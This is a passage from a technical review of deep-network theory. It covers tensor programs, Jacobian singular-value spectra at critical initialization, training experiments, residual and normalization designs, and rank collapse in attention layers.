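In the first sum, the weights are independent of the numbers they multiply, so it is Gaussian with variance σ_w² E[φ(h)²]. The second sum has n terms whose squared weights average σ_w²/n, so it converges to σ_w² E[φ′(h)]. Therefore

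Z(r) = σ_w² E[φ′(h)] Z(v) + Gaussian part.

For ReLU with σ_w² = 2, the coefficient of Z(v) is 2 × ½ = 1. If v has standard Gaussian coordinates, h has variance 2, φ(h) has mean square 1, and the Gaussian part of r has variance 2. Replacing Wᵀ with an independent matrix would remove the Z(v) correction.

| | Decoder Wᵀ | Independent decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Typical coordinate of r, with g a standard Gaussian | v + √2 g | √2 g |
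| Average of r_α v_α | 1 | 0 |
| Mean square of r | 3 | 2 |

We can check the second row directly. Since r·v = φ(h)·(Wv) = φ(h)·h, the average of r_α v_α is the mean of φ(h)h, which is 1 for ReLU.

In general, suppose x depends on earlier products Wᵀy_1, …, Wᵀy_k. The correction to Wx is then

σ_w² Σ_i E[∂Z(x)/∂G_i] Z(y_i),

where G_i is the Gaussian part of Wᵀy_i. The same formula holds with W and Wᵀ exchanged. For functions without a derivative, such as a step function, we can replace the expected derivatives with coefficients from a linear regression of Z(x) on the G_i. In a special case, the correction is the Onsager term of approximate message passing, an algorithm that recovers a signal from noisy linear measurements. That algorithm subtracts the term after each multiplication, whereas a tensor program keeps it.

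### When backward independence is right

Backpropagation also uses W_l in the forward pass and then W_lᵀ in the backward pass. Schoenholz and colleagues assumed that the backward matrices were independent of the forward ones, which is called the gradient independence assumption. *Tensor Programs II* (2020) gives a condition that justifies this assumption for calculating tangent kernels. *Tensor Programs III* states the condition in two parts: no weight matrix in the forward pass is the transpose of another, and the output weights have mean zero, are independent of all other parameters and appear nowhere else in the network.

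The correction formula shows why this works. Let e_l be the error backpropagated to x_l. The next step down computes W_lᵀ(φ′(h_l) e_l), and the only earlier use of W_l was h_l = W_l x_{l−1}. For a smooth activation, the correction is therefore

σ_w² E[φ″(h_l) e_l] x_{l−1}.

At the top layer, e_L is the vector of output weights. It is independent of h_L and has mean zero, so the expectation is zero. The error one layer down is then purely Gaussian, with mean zero and independent of that layer's pre-activations, so the same argument applies to each lower layer in turn.

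The assumption fails if the output weights have a nonzero mean. *Tensor Programs III* works through an example in which a vector x of ones passes through W with σ_w² = 1, the activation function is φ(h) = h², and the output is the average of the activations. The gradient with respect to x, multiplied by n, is 2WᵀWx. The average of its coordinates is 2‖Wx‖²/n, which tends to 2, while an independent backward matrix would give 0. The formula gives the right answer because e = 1 and φ″ = 2, so the correction is 2x. (One line of the paper prints the mean as 1, but the full calculation there gives 2.)

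Even when the condition holds, it justifies the assumption only at fixed depth. *Neural Tangent Kernel Beyond the Infinite-Width Limit* (2022) examines ratios of squared error lengths and squared activation lengths across layers. Assuming backward independence gives the correct mean for the error ratio alone, but not for the product of the error ratio and an activation ratio. The discrepancy does not vanish when depth grows in proportion to width.

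### Results for many architectures

Tensor programs were first applied to Gaussian-process limits, which *Tensor Programs I* (Yang, 2019) proved for networks built from any combination of recurrent, convolutional, attention and normalization layers. Writing a network as a tensor program shows that the averages over its last hidden layer converge, and the rest of the argument is the same as for fully connected networks. The theorem in that paper allowed a program to reuse W but not to combine it with Wᵀ. *Tensor Programs III* removed this restriction. If the output layer reuses a matrix from inside the network, the limit need not be Gaussian.

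*Tensor Programs II* applies the same approach to the neural tangent kernel, the inner product of the network's parameter gradients at two inputs. The gradient for W_l is the matrix δ_l x_{l−1}ᵀ, where δ_l is the error at the pre-activations. The inner product of two such matrices is

(δ_l·δ′_l)(x_{l−1}·x′_{l−1}),

with primes marking the second input. After scaling, each factor is an average over neurons, so the kernel converges to a deterministic value. *Tensor Programs IIb* extends this result from initialization to training.

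For the Jacobian, *Tensor Programs III* rewrites each moment as an average. If u has independent standard Gaussian coordinates and is independent of J, then

tr (JᵀJ)^k = E_u[uᵀ(JᵀJ)^k u],

where E_u averages over u alone. A program can compute (JᵀJ)^k u with 2kL matrix multiplications, since the slopes act coordinatewise. The usual proofs of random-matrix laws expand the trace into products of matrix entries, which is impractical here because the slopes are nonlinear functions of the same weights.

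For one critical ReLU layer and k = 2, JᵀJu = WᵀDWu, and the rules give a typical coordinate u + √2 g, as for the autoencoder. Its mean square is 3, which matches the earlier second moment from the S-transform, 1 + 2L, with L = 1. Applying the rules to all products of this kind proves that the weights are free from the slopes. The Jacobian's spectrum then follows for any architecture a program can express, as long as the slopes are bounded. For a complicated architecture, the calculation may require a more general version of free probability than the S-transform.

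### Non-Gaussian weights and recent extensions

The conditioning proof needs Gaussian weights, because other distributions change shape under linear constraints. Golikov and Yang used a different argument. They mix each non-Gaussian matrix A with a Gaussian matrix Ã of the same variance,

A(t) = cos(πt/2) Ã + sin(πt/2) A,

and follow every average in the program as t goes from 0 to 1. This mixture keeps the variance constant, and the averages change by an amount of order n^(−1/2). The limits are therefore the same, including the limiting spectrum of J. The proof requires hidden weights with mean zero, equal variance and bounded moments of every order after scaling by √n, so it excludes heavy tails. It also requires smooth functions throughout the program. ReLU fails this condition, although a separate theorem for Lipschitz functions covers the Gaussian-process limit of ReLU networks.

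The distribution of the input weights can still matter. Suppose a network has a single input equal to 1 and an activation function that is 1 between −½ and ½ and zero elsewhere. If the input weights are ±1, no neuron in the first layer is active. With standard Gaussian input weights, about 38% are active. Both distributions have variance 1, but each neuron has only one input weight, so there is no sum over many weights to average out the difference between the distributions. The distribution of the biases can matter in the same way.

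Researchers have also extended the theorem to other kinds of training. Adam and similar optimizers apply a nonlinear function to each entry of the gradient matrix, so the update is no longer a product e xᵀ. Littwin and Yang proved a master theorem for such optimizers in 2023. *Transferable Graph Metanetworks* (2026) relies on it to study infinite-width limits of training. *μpscaling small models* (2026) adapts it to networks widened partway through training by showing that the original operations can express the widening.

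*Infinite-Width Limit of a Single Attention Layer* (2025) treats attention scores that stay random as the width grows, a case the original theorem for averages did not cover.

The master theorem does not specify how large n must be for the limit to be a good approximation. For forward passes with Lipschitz activations, *Quantitative Gaussian-Process limits of Tensor Programs* (Agazzi, Mosig García and Trevisan, 2026) bounds the Wasserstein distance between the finite and infinite networks by a constant times the sum of 1/√m over the hidden widths m. The bound covers networks that reuse a matrix, such as recurrent ones, and an extension covers attention under an additional condition. It does not cover programs that use transposes, so it does not apply to backpropagation or to the moments of JᵀJ. The paper does not specify how the constant depends on the program.

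### What programs can establish about the norm

A program can bound ‖J‖ from below by power iteration. It starts from a random vector u, computes v_t = (JᵀJ)^t u, and measures the stretch ‖Jv_t‖/‖v_t‖. The stretch never exceeds ‖J‖, and repeated multiplication turns v_t towards the directions that J stretches most. For fixed t, the squared stretch converges to m_{2t+1}/m_{2t} as the width grows, where m_k is the k-th moment of the limiting spectrum and m_0 = 1. For critical ReLU networks with Gaussian weights, the moments give the following limits.

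| Multiplications by JᵀJ | Stretch, 1 layer | Stretch, 10 layers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.91 | 5.52 |
| 2 | 2.09 | 6.27 |
| 5 | 2.26 | 6.87 |
| 50 | 2.40 | 7.32 |
| Square root of the spectral edge | 2.41 | 7.38 |

The lower bound thus approaches the edge as t grows. An upper bound is harder. Let m_k(n) be the average k-th power of the squared singular values at width n. Since the largest value is one of n terms in this average,

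m_k(n)^(1/k) ≤ ‖J‖² ≤ n^(1/k) m_k(n)^(1/k).

If k is fixed, n^(1/k) grows without limit as the width n increases, and the upper bound becomes useless. At width 1,000, this factor is 2.0 for k = 10 and 1.10 for k = 72. To keep it near 1 as the width grows, k must grow at least in proportion to log n. The program then gets longer as n increases, but the master theorem covers only programs of fixed length. Extending the proof would require error bounds that remain useful as the program gets longer.

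Program averages alone cannot determine the norm. For example, take σ_w = 1 and replace W with W + 3abᵀ, where a and b are random unit vectors independent of each other and of everything in the program. If x is a vector in the program with coordinates of order 1, then b·x also has order 1 and each coordinate of a has order n^(−1/2), so the change in each coordinate of Wx vanishes as n grows. With continuous activations, every average in the program keeps the same limit, but the norm of the matrix rises from 2 to 3 + 1/3, by the rule for rank-one additions used earlier.

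If the program includes b as a starting vector, however, the outlier is immediately detectable. We can therefore use programs to prove that an outlier exists if we start them in a suitable direction, such as x_0 for the 20-layer network with φ(h) = √(1 + h²) discussed earlier. We can also use them to compute the vectors underlying the L special directions that arise with smooth activations. This could help determine whether these directions produce an outlier, but we would still need a strong-convergence argument to control all other directions.

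The tensor-program literature does not appear to contain a limit theorem for ‖J‖. *Tensor Programs III* uses operator norms only through the standard bound that the probability of a weight matrix having norm above a large constant r falls exponentially in rn. Kim and Yang use tensor programs for their limits but control the Jacobian's norm with a similar bound on the weights. *A Spectral Condition for Feature Learning* (2023) specifies how spectral norms should scale with width in a network that learns features, and proves that this scaling is equivalent to the maximal update parametrization, a rule for choosing initial weights and learning rates. The condition gives only orders of magnitude, so it does not determine the constant to which ‖J‖ converges.

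## Critical initialization and isometry: what the training experiments found

Infinite-width theory predicts that a very deep plain network, without skip connections or normalization, trains only if its initialization is close to critical, and experiments support this well. Among critical networks, those closer to dynamical isometry, meaning that all singular values of J are close to 1, have usually learned faster. But some networks of about 100 layers train even with badly conditioned Jacobians, and the most isometric network is not always the best.

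### How deep a network can train

Gradient descent can learn little from a network whose outputs no longer reflect how similar its inputs were, so Schoenholz and colleagues expected the correlation depth scale ξ to bound the trainable depth. In 2016 they trained tanh networks of 10 to 300 layers on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with weight variances from 1 to 4 and a bias variance of 0.05. They used stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and RMSProp, an optimizer that adapts the step size of each weight to its recent gradients. They recorded the training accuracy after a fixed number of steps, between 200 and 14,000.

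Networks could be trained up to a depth of about 6ξ, and this limit did not obviously depend on the dataset, the optimizer or the training time. With this bias variance, 6ξ is about 22 layers at σ_w² = 1 and 70 layers at σ_w² = 2.5. By that depth, differences in correlation have shrunk by a factor of e⁶, or about 400. The factor of six is an empirical finding that the theory does not explain.

In the ordered phase, gradients vanish at the same rate as correlations converge, so these runs alone can't show which of the two limits training. Schoenholz and colleagues separated them with dropout, which sets a random fraction of activations to zero. Two copies of the same input then receive different random masks and become less correlated, so ξ is finite at every weight variance, but the mean size of the gradient can still be stable. Dropping 1% of activations limited training to about 100 layers,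 whereas a network with dropout could be trained at any depth near χ = 1 if only gradient size mattered. A rough calculation from the correlation map gives ξ ≈ 15 in this case, so 6ξ ≈ 90.

These experiments measured how soon a network starts to fit its training data. All the trainable networks eventually reached 100% training accuracy, but their test accuracy on CIFAR-10 was only 55%. *Criticality versus uniformity in deep neural networks* (2023) later examined how saturation, where tanh flattens out, affects training along the critical curve, and concluded that criticality is necessary but not sufficient for the best trainability.

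### Critical networks with different spectra

In 2017, Pennington and colleagues compared networks that all had χ = 1 but had different singular value spectra. The networks had 200 layers of width 400 and were trained on CIFAR-10 with randomly altered copies of the images. They tested two tanh networks and a ReLU network, each with Gaussian and with orthogonal weights. They searched for the best learning rate in each case, trained for up to 100,000 steps with batches of 1,000 images, and averaged over 30 initializations. The variance formula given earlier predicts the following spread of the squared singular values, whose mean is 1 in every case.

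| Network | σ_w² | Predicted variance, orthogonal weights | Predicted variance, Gaussian weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanh, nearly linear | 1.05 | 0.9 | 201 |
| Tanh | 2 | 98 | 298 |
| ReLU | 2 | 200 | 400 |

The nearly linear tanh network with orthogonal initial weights learned fastest, several orders of magnitude faster than the ReLU networks. Replacing orthogonal weights with Gaussian ones greatly slowed this network but made little difference to the other two. The ranking was the same for SGD, SGD with momentum, RMSProp and Adam. In the nearly linear network, the choice of weights mattered much more than the choice of optimizer.

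The mean gain can't explain these differences because it was the same in every network. A stricter test would compare two networks in the table, the nearly linear Gaussian network and the orthogonal ReLU network, which have almost the same predicted variance and both have a predicted norm of about 23. If these properties determined learning speed, they would learn equally fast, but the paper does not discuss this pair.

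A second set of runs measured how training time grows with depth L in orthogonal tanh networks with q* = 0.025. The best learning rate fell as 1/L, and the number of steps needed to reach 25% accuracy grew as √L. Guessing gives 10% accuracy on this task, so the result describes only the start of training.

Xiao and colleagues extended the approach in 2018 by training plain convolutional networks with 10,000 layers. A convolutional layer preserves lengths exactly if each filter has an orthogonal matrix at its centre and zeros elsewhere, because it then applies the same rotation at every position. Isometry reduced the training error of these networks, according to Hayase and Karakida's summary in *The Spectrum of Fisher Information of Deep Networks Achieving Dynamical Isometry* (2021). The result shows that extreme depth alone does not prevent training, but it does not show that the extra layers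 are useful.

### Why the learning rate falls with depth

Even perfect isometry does not make the best learning rate independent of depth. Take one training example with output error r, and let the loss be ‖r‖²/2n. Write B_l for the Jacobian from the pre-activations of layer l to the output. A gradient step with learning rate η changes W_l by −(η/n) B_lᵀ r x_{l−1}ᵀ, which changes the output by −ηq B_l B_lᵀ r, where q is the mean squared activation. Adding up the layers gives

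r → (I − ηH) r, with H = q (B_1 B_1ᵀ + … + B_L B_Lᵀ).

Under isometry every B_l B_lᵀ is close to the identity, so H ≈ qL I. If ηqL > 2, the step overshoots so far that the error grows. Training is therefore stable only for

η < 2/(qL).

H has the same nonzero eigenvalues, up to scaling, as the Fisher information matrix for one input. This matrix measures how sensitive the output is to each combination of parameters. Hayase and Karakida proved that most of these eigenvalues concentrate at their maximum value, which grows in proportion to L. Their proof covers activations with two slopes, one of them zero, such as hard tanh, and assumes the weights and slopes are freely independent.

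The experiments tested the bound on orthogonal hard-tanh networks with q close to 1. Each network trained on 500 images, one at a time, with one pass for Fashion-MNIST or ten for CIFAR-10. Accuracy collapsed close to the line η = 2/L on both datasets. At large depth, some networks just above the line still had a low test loss, but their spectra had changed greatly since initialization. The CIFAR-10 networks also overfitted their 500 images, so isometry did not ensure good generalization.

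A smaller learning rate doesn't necessarily slow training. Each step multiplies the error by 1 − ηqL, so if the learning rate η falls as 1/L, the error shrinks equally fast at every depth. The √L slowdown that Pennington and colleagues measured must therefore have another cause, possibly that they held q* fixed, which lets the spectrum spread as depth increases.

Poor conditioning can lower the stable learning rate much further. For critical ReLU networks with Gaussian weights and n outputs, the mean eigenvalue of H is still qL. By the rules for free matrices, the mean squared eigenvalue is about q²(L² + 2L³/3). The largest eigenvalue is at least the ratio of the two, which is

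q(L + 2L²/3).

At 100 layers this is almost 70 times the value under isometry. Bounding each B_l by its norm shows that the largest eigenvalue is at most about eqL², so the stable learning rate falls as 1/L² rather than 1/L. Consistent with this, Pennington and colleagues also found that networks closer to isometry could use larger learning rates.

### A classifier has few outputs

The 1/L² estimate assumes about as many outputs as neurons per layer, but a CIFAR-10 classifier has only ten outputs. H is then a 10 × 10 matrix, and at fixed depth it approaches qL I as the width grows, even with Gaussian weights. Infinite-width theory therefore predicts almost no difference in H between Gaussian and orthogonal classifiers.

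Combette and colleagues calculated what happens at finite width for the neural tangent kernel. For one pair of inputs and d outputs, the kernel is a d × d matrix. They study smooth activations at the critical point with zero bias and find that the eigenvalues of this matrix have a spread of order

√(dL/n) for Gaussian weights and √(d/(nL)) for orthogonal weights,

while their mean stays of order 1. With d = 10, L = 200 and n = 400, as in the 2017 experiment, these expressions equal 2.2 and 0.01. The advantage of orthogonal weights in that experiment may therefore come largely from its depth-to-width ratio of 0.5. If so, it would shrink in a much wider network of the same depth.

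At this critical point, every layer of a tanh network contributes equally to the kernel, even though the mean squared singular value of J falls as 1/L with both Gaussian and orthogonal weights. J alone would suggest that the early layers hardly learn, but a layer's contribution also depends on the size of its activations. Their mean square at layer l is about 1/(2l), and the layers above multiply squared errors by about l/L during backpropagation. Each layer therefore contributes about 1/(2L), and the L contributions add up to about ½ at any depth, so the kernel neither vanishes nor explodes.

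Combette and colleagues checked the kernel calculation in untrained sine networks with 1,024 layers of width 1,024. The spread decreased with depth for orthogonal weights, as predicted. For Gaussian weights, it grew as predicted until the depth was comparable to the width, when further finite-width effects appeared.

### Training runs from 2025 and 2026

*Finite-width shift of the edge of chaos in deep neural networks* reports the most systematic recent test. The test used SGD with momentum to train plain networks of width 64, with 32 or 96 layers, for two epochs on MNIST. A pilot run selected each method's learning rate from three candidates, and 100 networks were then trained from independent initializations. The table shows mean test accuracy for six of the methods. "Tuned" means that q*, or the negative slope of a leaky ReLU, depends on the depth, and that the first layer starts with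 a signal of the intended size.

| Initialization | 32 layers | 96 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Tanh, Gaussian, σ_w² = 1 | 0.944 | 0.713 |
| Tanh, Gaussian, critical and tuned | 0.951 | 0.893 |
| Tanh, orthogonal, σ_w² = 1 | 0.954 | 0.943 |
| Tanh, orthogonal, critical and tuned | 0.958 | 0.955 |
| ReLU, Gaussian, σ_w² = 2 | 0.910 | 0.491 |
| Leaky ReLU, Gaussian, tuned | 0.940 | 0.925 |

The 96-layer leaky ReLU result averages only the 79 networks that did not diverge. At a third of the learning rate, all 100 networks trained, with a mean accuracy of 0.911.

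At 32 layers, the six methods differ by less than five percentage points. At 96 layers, switching from Gaussian to orthogonal weights at σ_w² = 1 raises accuracy from 0.713 to 0.943, although χ = 1 in both cases. As in the 2017 experiment, this change narrows the spectrum and reduces random variation between networks. The reduction in variation is particularly strong here because the depth is 1.5 times the width.

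The leaky ReLU result shows that a network can train well without isometry. Gaussian weights alone give the network's squared singular values a predicted variance of at least 96, yet the network reaches 0.925. Its tuning limits how much it compresses differences in similarity between inputs, a compression that ordinary ReLU networks cannot avoid. This supports Schoenholz and colleagues' emphasis on correlations, although the tuned network also had a different first layer.

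In the 96-layer tanh network with Gaussian weights, tuning to the infinite-width critical curve should shrink the typical squared gradient to about a sixth of its size from the output back to the first layer. Correcting the weight variance for finite width removes most of this shrinkage, but accuracy rose only from 0.893 to 0.903, a difference within statistical error. A moderate error in scale seems to matter little for final accuracy once the learning rate suits the network.

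Dadoun and colleagues also report that poorly conditioned networks can train. They trained ReLU networks with width 256 and Gaussian weights on MNIST for 70 passes, using SGD with a learning rate of 0.001. With σ_w² = 2, networks of up to 100 layers trained successfully, even though at 100 layers the infinite-width limit of ‖J‖ is 23 and half the singular values are zero. The 96-layer ReLU networks in the previous table did much worse, possibly because they were only a quarter as wide or because they trained for two passes instead of 70.

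In a similar experiment on Fashion-MNIST, Dadoun and colleagues varied the number shared by all the weights in a layer. Deep networks remained trainable when the resulting correlation between weights was low, but not when it was high. This result agrees with the direction of their theorem on the norm, though strong correlations also affect the gates.

### More isometry is not always better

Pennington and colleagues also followed the singular values of orthogonal tanh networks during training. Networks that started near isometry stayed near it for some time. Later in training, a small positive q* preserved isometry best, even though q* = 0 is the most isometric choice at initialization. A small positive q* also gave the fastest learning and the highest test accuracy.

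In the 2026 runs, 96-layer networks with orthogonal weights also trained faster at the tuned critical initialization than at σ_w² = 1, reaching 85% training accuracy in 112 steps instead of 197. Test accuracy rose from 0.943 to 0.955. The new first layer may account for part of both gains.

*Finite-width shift of the edge of chaos in deep neural networks* chooses q* by measuring how much information about the correlation between two inputs remains after they pass through a random tanh network. This information starts to fall once the network has compressed the range of differences between inputs by a factor of about e. This happens at q* = 0.31 for 32 layers and q* = 0.14 for 96, and at large depth the threshold q* falls as 1/√L. In training scans, accuracy was best at or somewhat below this amount of compression.

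Keeping the spectrum of an orthogonal tanh network fixed as depth grows requires the same 1/√L scaling. For the two values of q*, the variance formula gives a variance of about 6 for the squared singular values at both depths, compared with 32 and 96 for orthogonal ReLU networks. The best networks in these scans were therefore much closer to isometry than ReLU networks, but still nonlinear enough for their singular values to spread noticeably.

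### Is it the norm or the whole spectrum?

Pennington and colleagues found that training time in orthogonal tanh networks closely followed the predicted ‖J‖ as they varied q* and L. But q* and L also determine the variance and every other feature of the spectrum, so the result doesn't show whether training time depends on the norm or on one of those other features.

Comparing hard tanh with the error function could separate the effect of the norm on training from that of the mean and variance. In the deep orthogonal limits described earlier, the two activation functions can share the same mean and variance (¼) but have different largest singular values, 1.13 for hard tanh and 1.56 for the error function. If the norm limits training, hard tanh should tolerate a larger learning rate. The networks would need to be much wider than they are deep, so that random variation between initializations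 does not hide the difference, and have enough outputs for the largest singular value to affect the loss.

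## Residual connections, normalization and attention

A residual connection adds a block's input to its output, so the block's Jacobian is the identity plus a random matrix. If the random part shrinks fast enough as the network gets deeper, ‖J‖ can stay bounded at every depth. Layer normalization inside the block slows the growth of ‖J‖ in a similar way. Batch normalization without residual connections makes ‖J‖ grow exponentially with depth. In attention layers, ‖J‖ can stay random however wide the layer is, unless the number of tokens or attention heads also grows.

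### The identity plus a random matrix

Take blocks of the form x_l = x_{l−1} + β f_l(x_{l−1}). The function f_l is the branch, β sets its size, and B_l is its Jacobian, with mean squared singular value a. Then

J = (I + βB_L)(I + βB_{L−1}) ⋯ (I + βB_1).

One block changes the squared length of a unit vector u to

‖(I + βB)u‖² = 1 + 2β uᵀBu + β²‖Bu‖².

In a wide network, the middle term averages to zero and the last term averages to β²a, so the mean squared singular value of J tends to (1 + β²a)^L. With a = 1 and 100 blocks, this limit is 2^100, or about 10³⁰, for β = 1. For β = L^(−1/2), it is 1.01^100 ≈ 2.70, and it stays below e^a ≈ 2.72 at any depth.

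Scaling down the branch also reduces the random variation in log ‖Ju‖². If the branch has two Gaussian weight matrices with an activation between them, the middle term has variance 4β²a/n. With β = L^(−1/2), the variance of log ‖Ju‖² over all L blocks is about 4a/n at any depth. At width 256 and a = 1 this is 0.016, compared with 1.95 for a plain ReLU network of 100 layers. L/n therefore no longer determines whether the stretch of a fixed direction is self-averaging.

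Tarnowski, Warchoł and colleagues (2018), in *Dynamical Isometry is Achieved in Residual Networks in a Universal Way*, calculated the whole spectrum for a branch φ(W_l x + b_l) with weights of variance σ_w²/(nL). The higher moments of the branch come with higher powers of 1/L, so in a deep network only one number matters, the average over layers of c = σ_w² E[φ′(h)²]. The S-transform is

S(u) = exp(−c(1 + 2u)).

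The squared singular values have mean e^c and relative variance 2c. Minimizing z(u) as before gives the largest squared singular value in the bulk, e^(cs)(s + 1)/(s − 1), where s = √(1 + 2/c). The smallest is the reciprocal of the largest.

| c | Mean squared singular value | Smallest singular value in the bulk | Largest singular value in the bulk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | 1.13 | 0.60 | 1.66 |
| 1/2 | 1.65 | 0.35 | 2.83 |
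| 1 | 2.72 | 0.22 | 4.59 |

Any activation function can therefore come arbitrarily close to isometry if σ_w² makes c small enough. In plain networks this requires orthogonal weights and an activation that is nearly linear for most neurons. Tarnowski and colleagues set c = 1/8 in residual networks of 10 and 20 blocks with CIFAR-10 images as inputs. The spectra for ReLU, leaky ReLU, tanh, hard tanh, sigmoid and SELU nearly coincided. Most of these networks also learned at similar speeds, whereas their speeds differed more when all had the same weight variance. The sigmoid network was much slower despite having nearly the same spectrum, so the spectrum at initialization does not fully determine how a network trains.

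### Does the norm reach the edge?

For ReLU branches with two matrices, ‖J‖ at fixed depth tends to the square root of the spectral edge as width grows, which is about 4.6 for a = 1, β = L^(−1/2) and 100 blocks. The sign flips that make the gates independent of the weights in a plain network also work here, because the second matrix of each branch absorbs the signs. The product then contains only Gaussian matrices, the identity and independent gates, so strong convergence applies.

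With one matrix per branch, the bulk is the same but the norm can be far larger. ReLU outputs are never negative, so every branch adds a vector whose coordinates have a positive mean, and these means accumulate along the all-ones vector. Let m be the mean and q the mean square of the coordinates of x_l. Each block adds √(cq/(πL)) to m and (c/L)q + 2m√(cq/(πL)) to q. Without biases, J x_0 = x_L, so ‖J‖ is at least ‖x_L‖/‖x_0‖. Iterating these updates from m = 0 with c = 1 gives a ratio of about 150 after 100 blocks, more than thirty times the edge of the bulk. For large L, the ratio grows roughly as exp(√(cL/π)). At c = 1/8 and 20 blocks, it is about 1.5, which is inside the bulk.

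*Transforming Rank* measured this alignment in networks that also normalize the input of each branch. The mean outputs of any two ReLU branches had a correlation of 0.320, close to the predicted 1/π. Adding a second matrix reduced the correlation to zero within noise, because the matrix rotates each branch's mean in a different random direction. Tanh avoids the problem because its outputs have mean zero.

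### Layer normalization before or after the block

Layer normalization subtracts the mean of a vector's coordinates and divides by their standard deviation. A common variant, RMSNorm, only divides by the root mean square. Its Jacobian at a vector h is

N = (√n/‖h‖)(I − ĥĥᵀ), with ĥ = h/‖h‖.

It rescales every direction and removes the direction of h itself. The original transformer, the architecture behind most language models, normalizes after adding the branch (post-norm). Most current models normalize only the input of the branch (pre-norm). The block Jacobians are

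pre-norm: I + B_l N_l,  post-norm: N_l (I + B_l).

Suppose a two-matrix ReLU branch has output of mean square a when its input has mean square 1. Under pre-norm, the mean square of x_l grows to 1 + al, and the normalization divides the next branch's Jacobian by the square root of this. The gain of block l + 1 is therefore

1 + a/(1 + al) = (1 + a(l + 1))/(1 + al).

The product over all blocks telescopes to 1 + aL, so the mean squared singular value grows linearly with depth instead of exponentially. Transformers usually normalize once more at the end, which divides this value by 1 + aL and returns it to 1. Under post-norm, each block multiplies the value by 1 + a and the normalization divides it by the same factor, so it stays at 1.

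The singular values spread less under pre-norm than under post-norm. Relative variances add in free products, and a block with square weight matrices contributes (2a + 3a²)/(1 + a)² to the sum. Under post-norm, this contribution is the same for every block. Under pre-norm, a/(1 + al) replaces a, so the contributions fall roughly as 2/l and their sum grows only as 2 log L. The table compares designs with 100 blocks and a = 1. Its last column comes from the leading terms of the S-transform.

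| Design | Mean squared singular value | Relative variance | Largest singular value in the bulk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain critical ReLU network | 1 | 200 | 23 |
| Residual, β = 1, no normalization | 10³⁰ | 125 | 2 × 10¹⁶ |
| Residual, β = L^(−1/2) | 2.7 | 2 | 4.6 |
| Pre-norm with final normalization | 1 | 9 | About 5 |
| Post-norm | 1 | 125 | 18 |

The projections I − ĥĥᵀ do not change the bulk of the Jacobian's singular value spectrum, but proving that ‖J‖ converges in normalized networks would require determining whether the projections create outliers.

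Experiments in *Transforming Rank* agree with this. They measure effective rank, the exponential of the entropy of the singular values after scaling them to sum to 1. In residual networks of width 256, effective rank fell as fast with post-norm as without normalization, but levelled off with pre-norm. The projection reduced it by at most 0.4% of the full rank. On CIFAR-10, pre-norm networks trained successfully at every depth and weight scale tested. Post-norm accuracy fell towards chance where the effective rank had dropped to 1–2% of the width.

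Small branches help preserve rank, but they make the network act more like a collection of shallow networks than a deep one. Expanding J gives a sum over paths, each of which passes through some branches and skips the others. When the branches are small, the paths through only a few branches dominate the sum. Many large language models keep β = 1, which *Transforming Rank* takes as a sign that stronger branches may be useful.

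### Why batch normalization makes gradients explode

For each neuron, batch normalization subtracts the mean pre-activation over a batch of inputs and divides by the standard deviation. According to *A Mean Field Theory of Batch Normalization* (2019), this makes gradients grow exponentially with depth in networks without residual connections, and no choice of weight variances or activation function prevents it.

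A short calculation for a large batch shows why. Suppose that the inputs have become equally dissimilar, so that after normalization a neuron's pre-activations across the batch look like independent standard Gaussians z. The next layer's pre-activations have mean square σ_w² E[φ(z)²]. Of this, σ_w² (E[φ(z)])² is common to all inputs, and subtracting the batch mean removes it. Dividing by the standard deviation of what remains magnifies any perturbation, so the mean squared error changes per layer by the factor

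σ_w² E[φ′(z)²] / (σ_w² Var φ(z)) = E[φ′(z)²] / Var φ(z).

The weight variance cancels, so each layer multiplies the mean squared singular value of the Jacobian by E[φ′(z)²]/Var φ(z). This factor exceeds 1 for every nonlinear activation, because the Gaussian Poincaré inequality bounds Var φ(z) by E[φ′(z)²], with equality only if φ is a straight line. For ReLU the factor is π/(π − 1) ≈ 1.47, which compounds to about 2 × 10⁸ over 50 layers. For tanh it is about 1.18, which compounds to a few thousand. The spectral norm also explodes, since ‖J‖² is at least the mean squared singular value.

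The formula also explains why making the network nearly linear reduced the gradient explosion in *A Mean Field Theory of Batch Normalization*. The range of gradient sizes shrank dramatically after one optimization step, so the explosion is mainly a property of the initial weights.

Batch normalization makes the forward pass more predictable. *On Bridging the Gap between Mean Field and Finite Width* (2022) bounds how far the hidden representations deviate from their infinite-width values, and the bound depends only on width. Without batch normalization, comparable bounds grow with L/n.

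### The spectral gap in attention

An attention layer processes a sequence of T tokens, such as pieces of words, each represented by n numbers and stored as a row x_i of a T × n matrix X. The layer computes a score for each pair of tokens, p_ij = (W_Q x_i)·(W_K x_j)/√n, where W_Q and W_K are weight matrices. The softmax exponentiates the scores and divides each row by its sum, which gives a T × T attention matrix A. The output is AXW, where W is a third weight matrix, so each token's output is a weighted average of the rows of XW.

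Every row of A sums to 1, so A leaves the all-ones vector unchanged. If the scores are random, each entry is 1/T plus a fluctuation of size about σ/T, where σ is the relative standard deviation of the exponentiated scores. The averages form a matrix of rank one and norm 1. The fluctuations resemble a Gaussian matrix with norm 2σ/√T. Nait Saada, Naderi and Tanner (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, proved that for orthonormal tokens

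s_1(A) → 1 and √T s_2(A) → 2σ as T → ∞.

With standard Gaussian scores, σ ≈ 1.31, so at 1,000 tokens the second singular value is about 0.08. Because of the gap between the first and second singular values, the differences between tokens shrink at least twelvefold relative to the part they have in common, which passes through the layer. Researchers call this loss of distinct tokens rank collapse.

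Nait Saada and colleagues measure rank collapse by the stable rank of XXᵀ, the sum of its squared singular values divided by the largest of these squares. After l attention layers, the stable rank tends to 1 as T grows. They state that the difference from 1 is of order T^(1−4l), but their bounds on the singular values give only T^(1−2l). The limit is correct, but the stated rate is too fast, because the difference after one layer is of order 1/T.

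They remedy this by subtracting 1/T from every entry of A, which removes the outlier. In their simulations, this prevented the collapse with growing T and slowed the collapse with depth. Residual connections and layer normalization alone did not prevent the stable rank from falling towards 1 as T grew. However, if the scores are close to zero, A is nearly uniform and subtracting 1/T leaves almost nothing.

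### What the gap means for J

If we treat the attention matrices as independent of the input, the Jacobian of a stack of attention layers is a Kronecker product,

J = (A_L ⋯ A_1) ⊗ (W_1 ⋯ W_L)ᵀ.

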